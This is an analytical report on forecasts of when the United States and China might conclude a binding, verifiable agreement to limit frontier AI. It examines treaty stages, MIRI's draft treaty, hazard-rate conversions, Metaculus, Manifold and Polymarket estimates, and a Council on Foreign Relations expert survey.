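# Forecasts of when a substantive international AI agreement could arrive

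## What is being forecast, and how to read a forecast with a date

A forecast of an international AI agreement is an estimate of when states will bind themselves to limit or monitor advanced AI, or of how probable that is by a given date. Such forecasts come from prediction platform users, surveyed experts, research groups that write scenarios, and wargame players. The United States and China lead the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, but as of December 2026 no agreement in force obliges them to limit or monitor it. Governments have produced many other international texts about AI, and forecasters disagree about which should count.

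Two forecasters can put "an AI treaty by 2030" at 5% and 50% and still agree about what is likely to happen, if they mean different things by "treaty". The one at 5% may be thinking of a ratified treaty with inspectors in American and Chinese data centres, while the one at 50% would accept a joint declaration from a summit. Suppose both think there is a 50% chance of some US–China text on AI by 2030, and a 10% chance that such a text, if it comes, has binding limits and inspections. Both would then put the chance of any text at 50%, and the chance of one with binding limits and inspections at 50% × 10% = 5%.

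### The stages of a treaty

A treaty comes into being in steps, each with its own date. States first agree to negotiate, usually by giving a conference or committee a mandate to do so. Negotiators then settle a text and adopt it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adoption requires the consent of every state that helped draw up the text or, at an international conference, a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting.

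Signature comes next, but for most major treaties it does not create the main obligations. A state that has signed must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, at least until it makes clear that it will not join. It takes on the full obligations only by ratifying the treaty, which is the formal act of consent. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, the gap between signature and ratification gives governments time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. Finally, the treaty enters into force on the terms set in its text, commonly after a fixed number of ratifications. A state is a party once it has consented and the treaty is in force for it.

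The High Seas Treaty, a UN agreement on marine life beyond national waters, shows how far apart these dates can be. According to IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force*, governments adopted the text on 19 June 2023 and opened it for signature that September. Morocco deposited the sixtieth ratification on 19 September 2025. According to ASIL, this started a 120-day countdown, and the treaty took effect on 17 January 2026. So a question about "a high seas treaty by the end of 2023" resolves yes if adoption or signature is enough, and no if the treaty must be in force. On the day it took effect, the treaty had 145 signatories but only 83 parties. China had ratified it, and the United States had signed without ratifying, according to Chronicle India's *Global High Seas Biodiversity Treaty (BBNJ) Comes into Force*.

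The length of the high seas treaty negotiation depends on when one starts counting. Ackerson, in *Governing the Unowned Ocean*, counts a little over five years, while Mishra (2025), in *UN 'high seas' treaty clears ratification threshold*, counts nearly two decades. Anyone who uses past treaties as a base rate, a starting estimate drawn from how often or how fast similar agreements have happened before, first has to choose when each negotiation began.

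Some treaties wait much longer for ratifications. A United Nations conference adopted the Vienna Convention in May 1969, but the convention did not enter into force until January 1980. Two governments can move much faster by agreeing that signature alone commits them, or by exchanging a pair of diplomatic notes. According to the Treaty Collection, governments like exchanging notes because it is fast and sometimes because it avoids a vote in the legislature. A US–China agreement could take that route, so the pace of large multilateral treaties is a poor lower bound on how long it would take.

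### What separates a treaty from a declaration

Whether a document is a treaty depends on whether the states meant to create legal rights and duties, not on its name. The Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". Diplomats often call a document a "declaration" to show that they intend no obligation, but the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty.

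It can be hard to tell whether the participants in an agreement intended it to be legally binding, and the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, is still working out guidance. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) presents the draft that the Commission's drafting committee reached in June. Under the draft, a clause stating that a text is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to show what the participants intended, but other clauses can contradict it, such as one that sets up a procedure for settling disputes. Without such a statement, lawyers have to weigh all the elements together in each case. The committee has postponed the list of indicators to a later session. A forecasting question that asks only for "a treaty" could therefore require its judges to resolve a legal question that specialists are still working on.

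### Four tests of a substantive agreement

In this report, an agreement counts as substantive for restraining AI if it is legally binding, imposes a real limit or a duty to monitor, includes both the United States and China, and gives the parties some means of verifying that the others comply. Each criterion has cases that are hard to classify.

An agreement could succeed in restraining AI development and still fail the test for legal force. Suppose two presidents agree privately, without writing anything down, that neither country will train an AI system above a certain size, and both keep their word for years. The Vienna Convention's rules cover only written agreements, but the Convention expressly leaves open that unwritten ones can have legal force. According to the Treaty Collection, unwritten agreements are rare and can bind as a treaty does if the participants intended them to. An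 outsider could seldom show that intent, so the presidents' agreement would fail the test unless they made it public that they regarded themselves as legally committed.

An agreement must impose a real limit or monitoring duty to count, which excludes binding treaties that leave frontier development unchanged. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the standard example. Framework treaties are harder to classify, because states first accept general aims and add specific duties later in a protocol. Governments protected the ozone layer this way, with a framework convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in 1987. If states concluded an AI framework in 2029 and a protocol with limits in 2031, only the protocol would count, although by 2029 a good forecaster would have become much more confident that a qualifying agreement was coming.

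A treaty does not meet the membership requirement if the United States has signed but not ratified it, however many other parties it has. This could happen, as it did with the High Seas Treaty. Other countries matter too, but the United States and China are close enough in AI that neither can be left out. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Taiwan is a difficult case because it makes most of the world's AI chips, yet many states do not recognise it. It is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by that treaty's principles and admits international inspectors. An AI agreement with a similar side arrangement should not fail the requirement just because Taiwan has not ratified it.

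An AI treaty modelled on the Biological Weapons Convention of 1975, a binding ban without an inspectorate, would fail the verification requirement. It is less clear whether to count an agreement that each side polices with its own satellites and spies, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the treaty limiting missile defences. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an old one, so a limit on training needs further checks, though a limit on building data centres might not.

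There is a good case for a looser standard. Finke concludes that if states had no technical means of stopping one another's AI development, their main reason to comply with an agreement would be the damage a violation does to their reputation. If that is right, legal form matters less than the word "treaty" suggests, because a public promise between two presidents also puts reputation at stake. Non-binding texts can also gain legal force over time. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights created no legal obligations in 1948, but parts of it have since become customary law. Binding treaties can also fail, as when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons.

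The looser standard is harder to apply in practice. A ratification has a date and a public record, but whether an informal promise changed what a government did may stay unclear for years, and the answer depends on what the government would have done otherwise. It makes sense to keep the four tests for the headline question and give informal restraint its own question and probability, because a single probability covering both would be hard to interpret.

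### A draft that passes all four

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published the full text of a possible agreement in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets it out as a treaty, with parties, obligations and a withdrawal clause. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto decisions of the technical body below it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

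The main limit applies to training, the stage at which developers create a model by running enormous numbers of calculations, which the draft counts in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Parties would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could start only after on-site inspectors from both countries had approved them in writing. Smaller runs would be free of oversight. The limits are deliberately low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly four times the maximum. Because better algorithms can produce more capable models with the same computation, the draft also restricts research that would advance general AI capabilities.

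Verification starts with chips. Any cluster with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Each party would accept up to twenty challenge inspections a year, and whistleblowers would have protection and a route to asylum. The research ban is harder to check because counting chips doesn't reveal what research people are doing. Scher and colleagues rely on interviews, intelligence work, and the small number of people with the relevant skills, perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) attempts to work out this part in more detail. The draft passes the verification test on paper, but nobody has tried its methods at this scale.

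MIRI's researchers also outline how governments might get there in stages, which helps forecasters separate milestones that people tend to treat as one. In stage one, the American and Chinese heads of state issue a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Stage two adds secure channels between officials, yearly confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs. In stage three, the two governments negotiate limits and test ways of verifying chip use. The full agreement takes effect in stage four, and two later stages concern preparing for superintelligence and eventually building it safely. A loosely worded question about "a US–China AI agreement" could resolve yes at stage one. Advance notice in stage two would satisfy the monitoring test if it were a legal duty, but all four tests would not be met until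 stage four.

### How to read a probability with a date

A forecasting question's resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether it resolves as yes or no. Public platforms such as Metaculus show them below the headline, and they often matter more than the headline. For an AI agreement, they should specify which step counts (signature, ratification or entry into force), which states must take it, what the text must contain, and who decides unclear cases.

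A probability "by 2030" is cumulative. It covers the whole period from now until the deadline, so if the criteria are the same, it can't be lower for a later date than for an earlier one. An agreement counts once it is reached, even if it later collapses, unless the criteria also require it to last. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union concluded a treaty of unlimited duration on intermediate-range missiles in 1987, and the United States withdrew in 2019. An earlier forecast of such a treaty "by 2020" would still have been correct.

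To compare forecasts with different deadlines, it helps to convert them into a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Call the rate h. In a very short interval Δ the chance that nothing happens is 1 − hΔ. Multiply this over all the short intervals in a period of length t, and the chance that nothing happens in the whole period comes to exp(−ht). What remains is the chance of an agreement:

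P(by time t) = 1 − exp(−ht)

If a forecaster in December 2026 gives 10% for an agreement by the end of 2030, four years away, h is about 0.026 a year. At that rate, the probability of an agreement by the end of 2035, nine years away, is 21%. Someone who says "10% by 2030" and someone who says "21% by 2035" may therefore hold the same view. If two years then pass without an agreement, the forecast for 2030 should fall to about 5%, only because less time is left.

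Assuming a constant rate simplifies the calculation, but for treaties the assumption is probably wrong both early and late in the forecast period. The assumed rate is too high early on because negotiation and ratification take time. The 1991 START treaty on strategic nuclear arms took nine years of intermittent talks. If an AI treaty took as long as the High Seas Treaty to go from adoption to entry into force, about 31 months, states would have to adopt the text by the middle of 2028 for it to be in force by the end of 2030. Later, the actual rate might rise as governments grow more worried, or jump after an accident.

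The chance of an agreement might also fall with time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates five of them as almost impossible to reverse. One is progress in algorithms, which cuts the computation needed for a given level of ability by an estimated factor of three to sixty each year, so inspectors have to watch ever smaller clusters. Another is the creation of a dangerous model, because the files that make up a top open model take only about a terabyte, and a state could hardly prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Barnett works at MIRI and wants governments to act soon, but proving a deletion would be difficult regardless of anyone's politics. An agreement that must pass the verification test could therefore become less likely with time even as governments want it more, while a declaration without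 inspections does not face this obstacle.

If the hazard changes over time, the formula still works with ht replaced by the sum of the yearly rates. The formula is useful for checking forecasts. For example, a forecaster who gives 5% by 2030 and 60% by 2035 expects the yearly rate to become many times higher after 2030, and should be able to explain why.

Once a deadline has passed, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over questions. Lower is better. If no treaty arrives, a forecast of 5% scores (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025 and a forecast of 50% scores (0.50 − 0)² = 0.25. If one does arrive, the scores are 0.9025 and 0.25. One question is not enough to judge who forecasts well, because an event with a 5% chance happens one time in twenty. The score also barely distinguishes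 between small probabilities when the answer is no. Forecasts of 1% and 5% then score 0.0001 and 0.0025, a difference too small to notice in an average over many questions, even though one forecaster thought a treaty five times as likely as the other did.

### Scenarios and demands

Many of the dates in writing about AI agreements have no probability attached. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines one such set, from the "Plan A" of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI development. In that plan, Washington and Beijing agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence. They halt work on more capable systems in 2035, once AI matches the best human experts, and resume it in 2040. The dates in a scenario like this show what would have to happen and in what order, so it is fair to check whether the events fit together logically. *Agreements Have a Clock* does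 this by examining whether each country could respond in time if the other secretly pushed ahead. A detailed plan could pass that test and still be very unlikely to come true, because every added detail is one more thing that has to go right.

A demand concerns what ought to happen. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Their signatures are evidence of public pressure, which may make an agreement more likely, but not that the signatories expect one. When a demand has a deadline, the date usually expresses urgency, and reading it as a prediction makes people who were not forecasting look like bad forecasters.

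The MIRI paper contains all of these kinds of statement. Its draft treaty is a proposal. Its six stages, which it calls "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation", have no dates. It also makes a short-range prediction that governments are "not going to" implement the agreement tomorrow, because the political will does not exist. Scher and colleagues believe that the will to act would appear if world leaders understood the risks, which is a conditional forecast. Any estimate of when such an agreement could arrive depends mostly on that belief, and the paper does not quantify it.

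## The Metaculus questions on a US–China AI treaty, and other prediction markets

In March 2024, two nearly identical questions about a US–China AI treaty opened on Metaculus, a website where volunteers enter probabilities and earn points for accuracy. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) resolves yes only if both countries have joined a treaty "that controls or monitors AI development". *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development be signed* requires only their signatures. In January 2025, forecasters gave a 71% chance that both countries would sign such a treaty before 2040. Three months earlier, they had given a 37% chance that both would be party to one.

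Both headlines come close to this report's definition of a substantive agreement, but they don't require verification. A treaty that required Washington and Beijing to tell each other about large training runs would probably count under either headline, even if neither side could check the other's reports. The headlines also don't specify the kind of treaty forecasters should picture, which matters for the gap between the two questions.

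Metaculus combines the individual answers into a community prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent entries. The estimates have moved as follows.

| Date | Question | Before 2030 | Before 2035 | Before 2040 | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Party | 20% | 30% | 37% | – |
| January 2025 | Signing | 35% | 59% | 71% | 19 |
| July 2025 | Party | 19% | 30% | 40% | – |
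| August–October 2025 | Signing | 26% | 40% | 50% | 26 |
| October 2025 | Party | 16% | 25% | – | 22 |

The oldest figures here are from Metaculus in October 2024, and the newest are more than a year old. Few people paid attention to the two Metaculus questions at any point. Both belong to *Forecasting AI Futures*, a collection of eleven questions that had two followers in the second half of 2025.

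The signing headline uses the word "before", so its 2030 estimate covers treaties up to the end of 2029. The party question almost certainly has the same cutoff, because its row for 2025 resolved as no on 1 January 2025, which means that each year stands for its first day. But its headline uses the phrase "in the following years", so a forecaster could reasonably think that a treaty in the middle of 2030 would count for 2030. Anyone who read it that way allowed an extra year for a treaty and, if anything, gave a slightly higher probability.

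That 2025 row is also the only part of either question that has been scored. The community put the chance at about 1% and earned 98.2, on a scale where a perfect forecast gets 100 and a 50% forecast gets 0. Few people would have expected a US–China AI treaty within ten months, so the score is almost no evidence of how good the later estimates are.

### Changes of mind and the passing of time

The party estimates fell between October 2024 and October 2025 mostly because there was a year less in which to reach an agreement, not because forecasters became more pessimistic. The 20% estimate for 2030 implied a hazard rate of about 4.3% a year. With one year less at that rate, the chance falls to 16.5%, close to the actual estimate of 16%. The same adjustment lowers the 30% estimate for 2035 to 27%, compared with an actual estimate of 25%.

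The estimates on the signing question fell by more than the passage of time would explain. In January 2025 they implied a chance of close to 9% a year before 2030, so the nine months to October should have lowered the 2030 figure from 35% to about 31% and the 2040 figure from 71% to 69%. They fell instead to 26% and 50%. Either forecasters changed their minds about the long run, or different forecasters took part. The number of participants rose from 19 to 26 over the period, and seven newcomers can move the median of such a small group a long way, especially when recent forecasts count for more. The figures had been steady before that, with Metaculus showing 35%, 58% and 70% at a date that was probably December 2024.

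### How much ratification can explain

Forecasts on the questions should differ somewhat, because states often sign treaties and never ratify them. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, and neither has ratified it thirty years later. The treaty would have satisfied a question about signing in 1996, but it still wouldn't satisfy one that requires both countries to be parties.

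The latest figures imply a 62% chance (16/26) that a treaty signed by the 2030 deadline would also have both countries as parties by then, and a 63% chance (25/40) for 2035. On its own, the 2030 figure is believable, because American ratification normally needs two-thirds of the Senate and a treaty signed in 2029 would leave little time for that.

The share of signed treaties that bind both countries hardly rises between 2030 and 2035, which delay alone would not explain. If signing happens at a steady rate before 2030, a lag of about 21 months between signature and membership would bring the 2030 figure from 26% down to 16%. The same lag would bring the 2035 figure from 40% down to only about 35%, because most treaties signed over a ten-year period would have had time to pass, but the estimate was 25%. To fit both years, about three in five signed treaties would have to bind both countries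 almost at once and the rest never. That is possible, since some agreements take effect on signature and the Senate could block others for good. But a realistic mixture would also include some delay, which should make the share visibly higher for 2035 than for 2030.

In the older figures, the share falls from 57% for 2030 to 52% for 2040, when it should rise. Forecasters apparently thought ratification was less likely with more time.

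Small samples can explain part of these gaps. Suppose individual answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The median of 20 answers then has a standard error of about 1.25 × 20/√20, or 5.6 points, and the difference between the medians of two separate groups has a standard error of about 8 points. The ten-point gap for 2030 in the latest figures is therefore only slightly bigger than one would expect from chance if the two groups held the same views on average. The 15-point gap for 2035 is less likely to arise by chance, and the older 34-point gap for 2040 is far too big to be explained that way. The calculation is rough because some people probably answered both questions, which reduces the noise, and recent answers get extra weight, which increases it.

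Either ratification or chance could explain the whole gap for 2030. Neither is enough alone for the later dates, where the most likely remaining cause is that the two questions attracted people with different opinions. The forecasters were not a random sample, and someone who thinks a treaty is a serious possibility has more reason to open a question about signing one.

### Why the rate halves after 2030

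The October 2025 party estimates also imply something odd about timing. There were then four and a quarter years left until 2030, and a 16% chance of a treaty leaves an 84% chance of none:

h = −ln(0.84) / 4.25 ≈ 0.041

That is about 4% a year. Between 2030 and 2035 the chance of still having no treaty falls from 84% to 75%:

h = ln(0.84 / 0.75) / 5 ≈ 0.023

The rate drops to about 2% a year. If the deadlines mean the end of each year instead of the start, the first figure falls to 3.3% and the second doesn't change, so the drop is smaller.

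Forecasters would be justified in putting most of the probability on early dates if, for example, they expected the opportunity for an agreement to close, either because AI becomes harder to monitor, as Barnett warns, or because one country gets so far ahead that it no longer wants a deal. A forecaster who expects AI far beyond human ability before 2030 has a good reason to do this.

A falling rate can also come from uncertainty about whether the two governments are open to a treaty. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that they are, in which case one arrives at a rate of 15% a year, and a two-in-three chance that they never will be. The chance of a treaty is then 16% before 2030 and 25% before 2035, which matches the Metaculus figures. The rate falls even if nothing in the world changes in 2030, because each year without a treaty is evidence that the governments are unwilling. If there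 is still no treaty by 2030, the chance that they are open to one will have fallen from 33% to 21%.

Allowing time for ratification has the opposite effect. If a treaty needs at least two years from October 2025 for talks, signature and ratification, the entire 16% probability must fall in the remaining 27 months. The rate would then be zero for two years, nearly 8% a year until the end of 2029, and 2% a year after that. It is hard to think of a course of diplomacy that would produce this pattern.

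Forecasters may not have had much of a theory behind the July 2025 estimates of 19%, 30% and 40%. These are roughly what people would enter if they picked a figure for 2030 and added ten points for each later date. Equal steps of ten points imply a falling rate between the first two periods here, whether or not anyone intended one. The signing estimates from January 2025 don't show this pattern, since their rate was about 9% a year both before 2030 and in the five years after. The halving of the rate on the party question is therefore weak evidence that forecasters expect the opportunity to close.

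### What different wording does to the estimate

Metaculus has a newer and more active question on whether the United States and China will reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029. In June 2026 it stood at 9%, with 144 forecasters. Its headline says "agreement", which covers more than a formal treaty, but its requirements are stricter than those of the treaty questions because monitoring alone doesn't appear to be enough. The last column of the table below converts each estimate into a yearly rate.

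| Event | Date of estimate | Estimate | Deadline | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New AI safety organisation with three G7 members | July 2026 | 35% | Before 2029 | 17% |
| US and China sign an AI treaty | August–October 2025 | 26% | Before 2030 | 7% |
| US and China are party to an AI treaty | October 2025 | 16% | Before 2030 | 4% |
| US and China agree to limit frontier AI | June 2026 | 9% | Before 2029 | 4% |
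| US signs a ban on autonomous weapons | October 2025 | 5% | Before 2031 | 1% |

The organisation at the top, from Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety be established*, would not have to include China or limit AI. Three G7 governments could satisfy the question, as worded in its title, by founding a research body. Metaculus put the probability at 40% in October 2025 and 35% by July 2026, a fall no larger than having nine fewer months before the deadline would produce. In comments on what drives the estimate, forecasters cite American opposition to AI safety agreements as lowering the probability and the chance of an AI disaster as raising it. Someone has also listed American opposition to international AI oversight as raising it, presumably by mistake.

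The question at the bottom, from Metaculus in 2021, is whether the United States will sign a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Only one country has to sign, and it has an extra year, yet 48 forecasters gave this a fifth of the probability that 26 forecasters gave to an AI treaty signed by both the United States and China. The two estimates can be consistent, because the United States might avoid a weapons ban but sign another kind of AI treaty. Still, states have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade, and this may have made forecasters more cautious about a ban than about a US–China treaty that nobody has begun to negotiate. If so, the estimate for the US–China treaty is too high.

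Manifold, a site where users create markets and bet play money on them, has several on international AI agreements. A share pays 1 if the event happens, so a price of 0.23 implies a probability of 23%. That is the price in *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, which runs to the end of 2033 and has nine traders. Either a formal agreement or a coordinated policy would count, but it must halt training or deployment above some threshold and be seriously enforced. The nine traders therefore think a global halt by 2034 is nearly as likely as Metaculus forecasters thought a treaty of any strength was by 2035.

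The criteria of other Manifold markets can also differ from what their titles suggest. One market is about whether AI safety advocates will achieve a significant global slowdown by the end of 2027. It requires two out of three developments: an agreement signed by at least three of the five leading AI countries, voluntary slowdowns at three of the five leading companies, or heavy regulation in three of the five countries. An international agreement is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the market to resolve yes. Another market covers a much smaller step, a US–China joint statement about a shared AI safety benchmark. Near-identical statements count as joint if the two governments publish them within 24 hours of each other.

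Manifold's *Will a international AI watchdog body enter into force* has a deadline of 30 May 2027, and the reason for the date is unusually explicit. It falls four years after a public letter on AI risk, and the International Atomic Energy Agency was created in 1957, less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed such an agency in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. The comparison makes an AI body by that date look more likely than it should, because Eisenhower led one of the governments that had to agree, while the letter's signatories did not.

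### Polymarket and Kalshi

Polymarket and Kalshi, the two large exchanges that take real money, do not appear to have listed a contract on an international AI treaty. Their AI contracts tend to have closer deadlines and simpler outcomes. In April 2026, Struct's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* listed Polymarket contracts on whether OpenAI would announce before 2027 that it had achieved AGI, and on whether a moratorium on AI data centres would pass before 2027.

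The closest prediction market to one on a treaty came with the Trump–Xi summit in May 2026. Polymarket let traders bet on whether the Trump administration would announce a "U.S.-China AI safety channel" by 22 May. Under the rules, as reproduced by Struct, announcing any formal dialogue or means of communication about AI safety, risk or governance would count, even if the channel never opened. Talks or expressions of interest would not. This is a lower bar than even a joint declaration of principles.

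The price was close to meaningless at first because there was so little trading. BetaPoly, a site that displays Polymarket data, showed no trades on 12 May, the day after the market opened. On 13 May, the price of a yes fell from 65 cents to 38 cents within about three hours. Seven traders had made eleven trades worth $72 in total, none above $13. Polymarket's *Trump-Xi Summit* page showed 47% later that day, on $151 of trading. By 17 May, traders had put in $8,846, and Polymarket showed 7%.

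It is unclear how the contract ended. On 24 May the tracking site Orrery displayed it at 100 cents, up 94 in a day, which would normally mean that it had resolved yes and that the 7% had been badly wrong. But Orrery also showed a contract on a halt to US arms sales to Taiwan jumping from 1 cent to 100, recorded no trading in either contract, and listed a dispute in the group. This looks more like a display fault than two surprising results, and it is not good evidence for either outcome.

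A small amount of money can move the price even in domestic markets that have been open for longer. On 15 May 2026, Polymarket put the chance of a US federal AI safety law before 2027 at 30%, after $98,190 of trading. By 3 June, ClearMarket, another tracker, had it at 9% after about $99,000, so roughly a thousand dollars of trading had cut the estimate by more than two-thirds.

Related contracts cover a pause by an AI company, which would be much easier than a treaty because it would not require governments to agree. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* stood at 4% for a pause before 2026, with 59 traders. In June 2026, a Kalshi contract was at 13% for a pause by any of four companies before 2027, according to Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*. On 10 October 2026, Polymarket advertised a 40%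 chance that Anthropic would pause training by the end of that month, according to 24/7 Wall St.

No published account of the resolution has surfaced, so the 40% can't be scored as right or wrong, though its three-week deadline would otherwise make it a useful check on these markets. The meaning of any result would also depend on the contract's wording. The Manifold market requires a company to announce that it is pausing all training runs above a certain size. Kalshi's rule covers a pause in "any AI research training or development" for safety reasons, so a company that stopped one experiment might satisfy it. The 24/7 Wall St. article treats the 40% as a threat to chip suppliers but doesn't give the contract's rules or the amount traded, so a reader can't tell whether the price referred to a serious halt.

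### Why the prices mislead

When trading is thin, the price mostly reflects the last trader's opinion. Someone who knows better can profit by correcting it, but in a market with $72 in it, the profit would be too small to justify an hour of reading. Kalshi limits how much each member can stake, but its terms for a contract on domestic AI legislation set the limit at $25,000, which is large compared with the sums above. Trading is thin because few people care enough to trade. Kalshi also bars anyone with significant inside information from trading, so an official who knew how talks were going could not legally make the price more accurate.

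Small crowds also produce odd forecasts when no money is at stake. On Metaculus, eleven forecasters gave a US–China AI treaty a 1% chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and 5% if it did not. This fivefold difference more plausibly comes from two or three people entering different small numbers than from TikTok's fate mattering that much to a treaty.

A distant deadline can also keep the price of an unlikely event too high. Suppose the moratorium market used real money and had seven years to run. For a trader who is certain that no moratorium will come, a "no" share is a promise of $1 in seven years. If the trader can earn 4% a year elsewhere, that dollar is worth 1/1.04⁷, or 76 cents, today. The trader won't pay more than that, so the price of "yes" can stay at 24% even if everyone is certain the event won't happen. Manifold's actual price is 23%. Its play money earns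 no bank interest, but users can bet it on something that resolves next week and then bet the winnings again, so they have a similar reason to avoid distant markets. The 23% price could therefore come from traders who think a moratorium has almost no chance. An exchange can reduce this effect by paying interest on open positions.

Some traders believe that AI will cause a catastrophe if there is no treaty. They have less reason to buy "no" shares, because the payout would be worthless to them in a catastrophe. This also keeps the price of "yes" too high.

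Manifold traders bet play money, so they don't risk their savings, but they also have less reason to do research. Each market also depends on the judgement of its creator, who can bet in it. One Manifold market on events in 2026 includes an international treaty or agreement on AI among its options. In late December 2025 its creator was still explaining what several of the options meant. For example, traders learned that the creator had a chess rating of about 1900, which they needed to know for the option on a language model beating the creator at chess. A trader betting on the treaty option has to estimate both what governments will do and what the creator will accept. Polymarket traders face a similar risk because it uses a system called UMA, in which approved users propose an outcome, others can dispute it, and holders of UMA's digital tokens vote when they disagree.

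A short deadline doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Kalshi has contracts on the price of computing power, which is published and can be forecast without any judgement about diplomacy. The research firm Allium found that the contracts' prices were typically about 10% away from the final value two days before closing (Fortune, 2026). Fortune expects the prices to become more accurate as more people trade.

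### What can be said for them

These estimates are still easier to check than most commentary on AI diplomacy because they give dates and numbers. More trading also improves them. The price of the safety-channel contract on 17 May was based on about sixty times as much money as the price on 13 May, so it would be unfair to judge the market by its first afternoon.

Some of the distortions cancel out in comparisons. If a distant deadline inflates every unlikely outcome by a similar amount, the difference between two contracts with the same deadline is still informative. Metaculus mostly avoids the lock-up problem because its forecasters don't stake money and can revise their answers freely, although points awarded in 2035 are a weak incentive to forecast carefully today.

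The best evidence in Metaculus's favour is that the small party question and the larger question about limiting frontier AI imply nearly the same rate. If forecasters haven't changed their minds, the party question's 16% should have shrunk to about 12% by December 2026. Extending the larger question's 9% to the same deadline, the end of 2029, gives about 11%. The agreement may be partly luck, since the questions' headlines differ, and both crowds come from the same website and probably read the same news. But a few newcomers would shift a forecast from 144 people much less than one from 22, so the larger question deserves more weight than either 2024 question.

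## The Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 experts on AI governance by 2035

The older Metaculus estimates of a US–China treaty came from a few dozen volunteers. In spring 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank and membership organisation, asked several hundred people who work in or around foreign policy a related question. Brandt and Segal reported the results on 30 July in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power by 2035*.

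CFR recruited respondents by emailing its individual and corporate members and the Council of Councils, its global network of foreign policy institutes. It collected 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026. The treaty question was in the third of the survey's four sections, and 119 people answered only the first two. At most 243 people therefore answered the treaty question, fewer than the 350 in the headline of CFR's summary.

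About 230 respondents gave details about themselves. Of these, 84% worked mainly from North America and 3% (about seven people) from East Asia and the Pacific. Four in ten were 65 or older. Nearly three-quarters rated their knowledge of international relations at four or five out of five, but only 39% rated their technical knowledge of AI that highly. The results are therefore good evidence of what the American foreign policy establishment expects but much weaker evidence of what Beijing would accept.

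### The treaty question

In its questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, CFR asked how likely it is that by 2035 "a multilateral treaty or convention will be in force" that places legally binding obligations on how its signatories develop or deploy frontier AI. The treaty must also have "a verification or enforcement mechanism beyond voluntary reporting". CFR gave the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards system as the model.

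Respondents answered on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely." Brandt and Segal give no percentages for this question in their written commentary, and CFR's summary article doesn't mention the question. The figure that CFR puts first, more than 80% expecting fragmented governance, comes from a different question.

CFR's wording is looser than the four tests of a substantive agreement in some ways and stricter in another. A treaty between the European Union, Japan and Brazil, with inspectors in their own data centres, would count even if the United States and China stayed out. A treaty that fines violators but has no inspectors would also count, because of the words "or enforcement". A treaty between only the United States and China would pass all four tests but would not count, because it is not multilateral.

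### What "unlikely" can and cannot tell

Because the question has a single deadline, the answers give almost no information about timing. Someone who expects a treaty in 2037 and someone who thinks there will never be one could both answer "very unlikely". Metaculus, by contrast, has estimates for 2030, 2035 and 2040, so readers can work out when forecasters think an agreement is most probable.

People also attach very different probabilities to the same phrase. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to write that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials in charge of the estimate, later asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

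A questionnaire can avoid this by printing probabilities next to the words, as Zhang and Dafoe did in a 2019 survey of American opinion on AI. In their questionnaire (*Appendix B*), "very unlikely" means a chance of less than 5%, "unlikely" 5–20%, and "somewhat unlikely" 20–40%. CFR's scale has no such ranges. If its respondents used the same ones, "unlikely" by the end of 2035 would cover hazard rates from about 0.5% to 2.3% a year. The Metaculus estimate of 25% for a treaty that binds both countries before 2035 would be "somewhat unlikely" on that scale, an answer CFR didn't offer. So we can't tell whether the two groups substantially agree or disagree.

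The middle answer, "neither likely nor unlikely", is even harder to interpret. It could mean a 50% chance, but the question was compulsory and had no "don't know" option, so people without a view probably chose it too.

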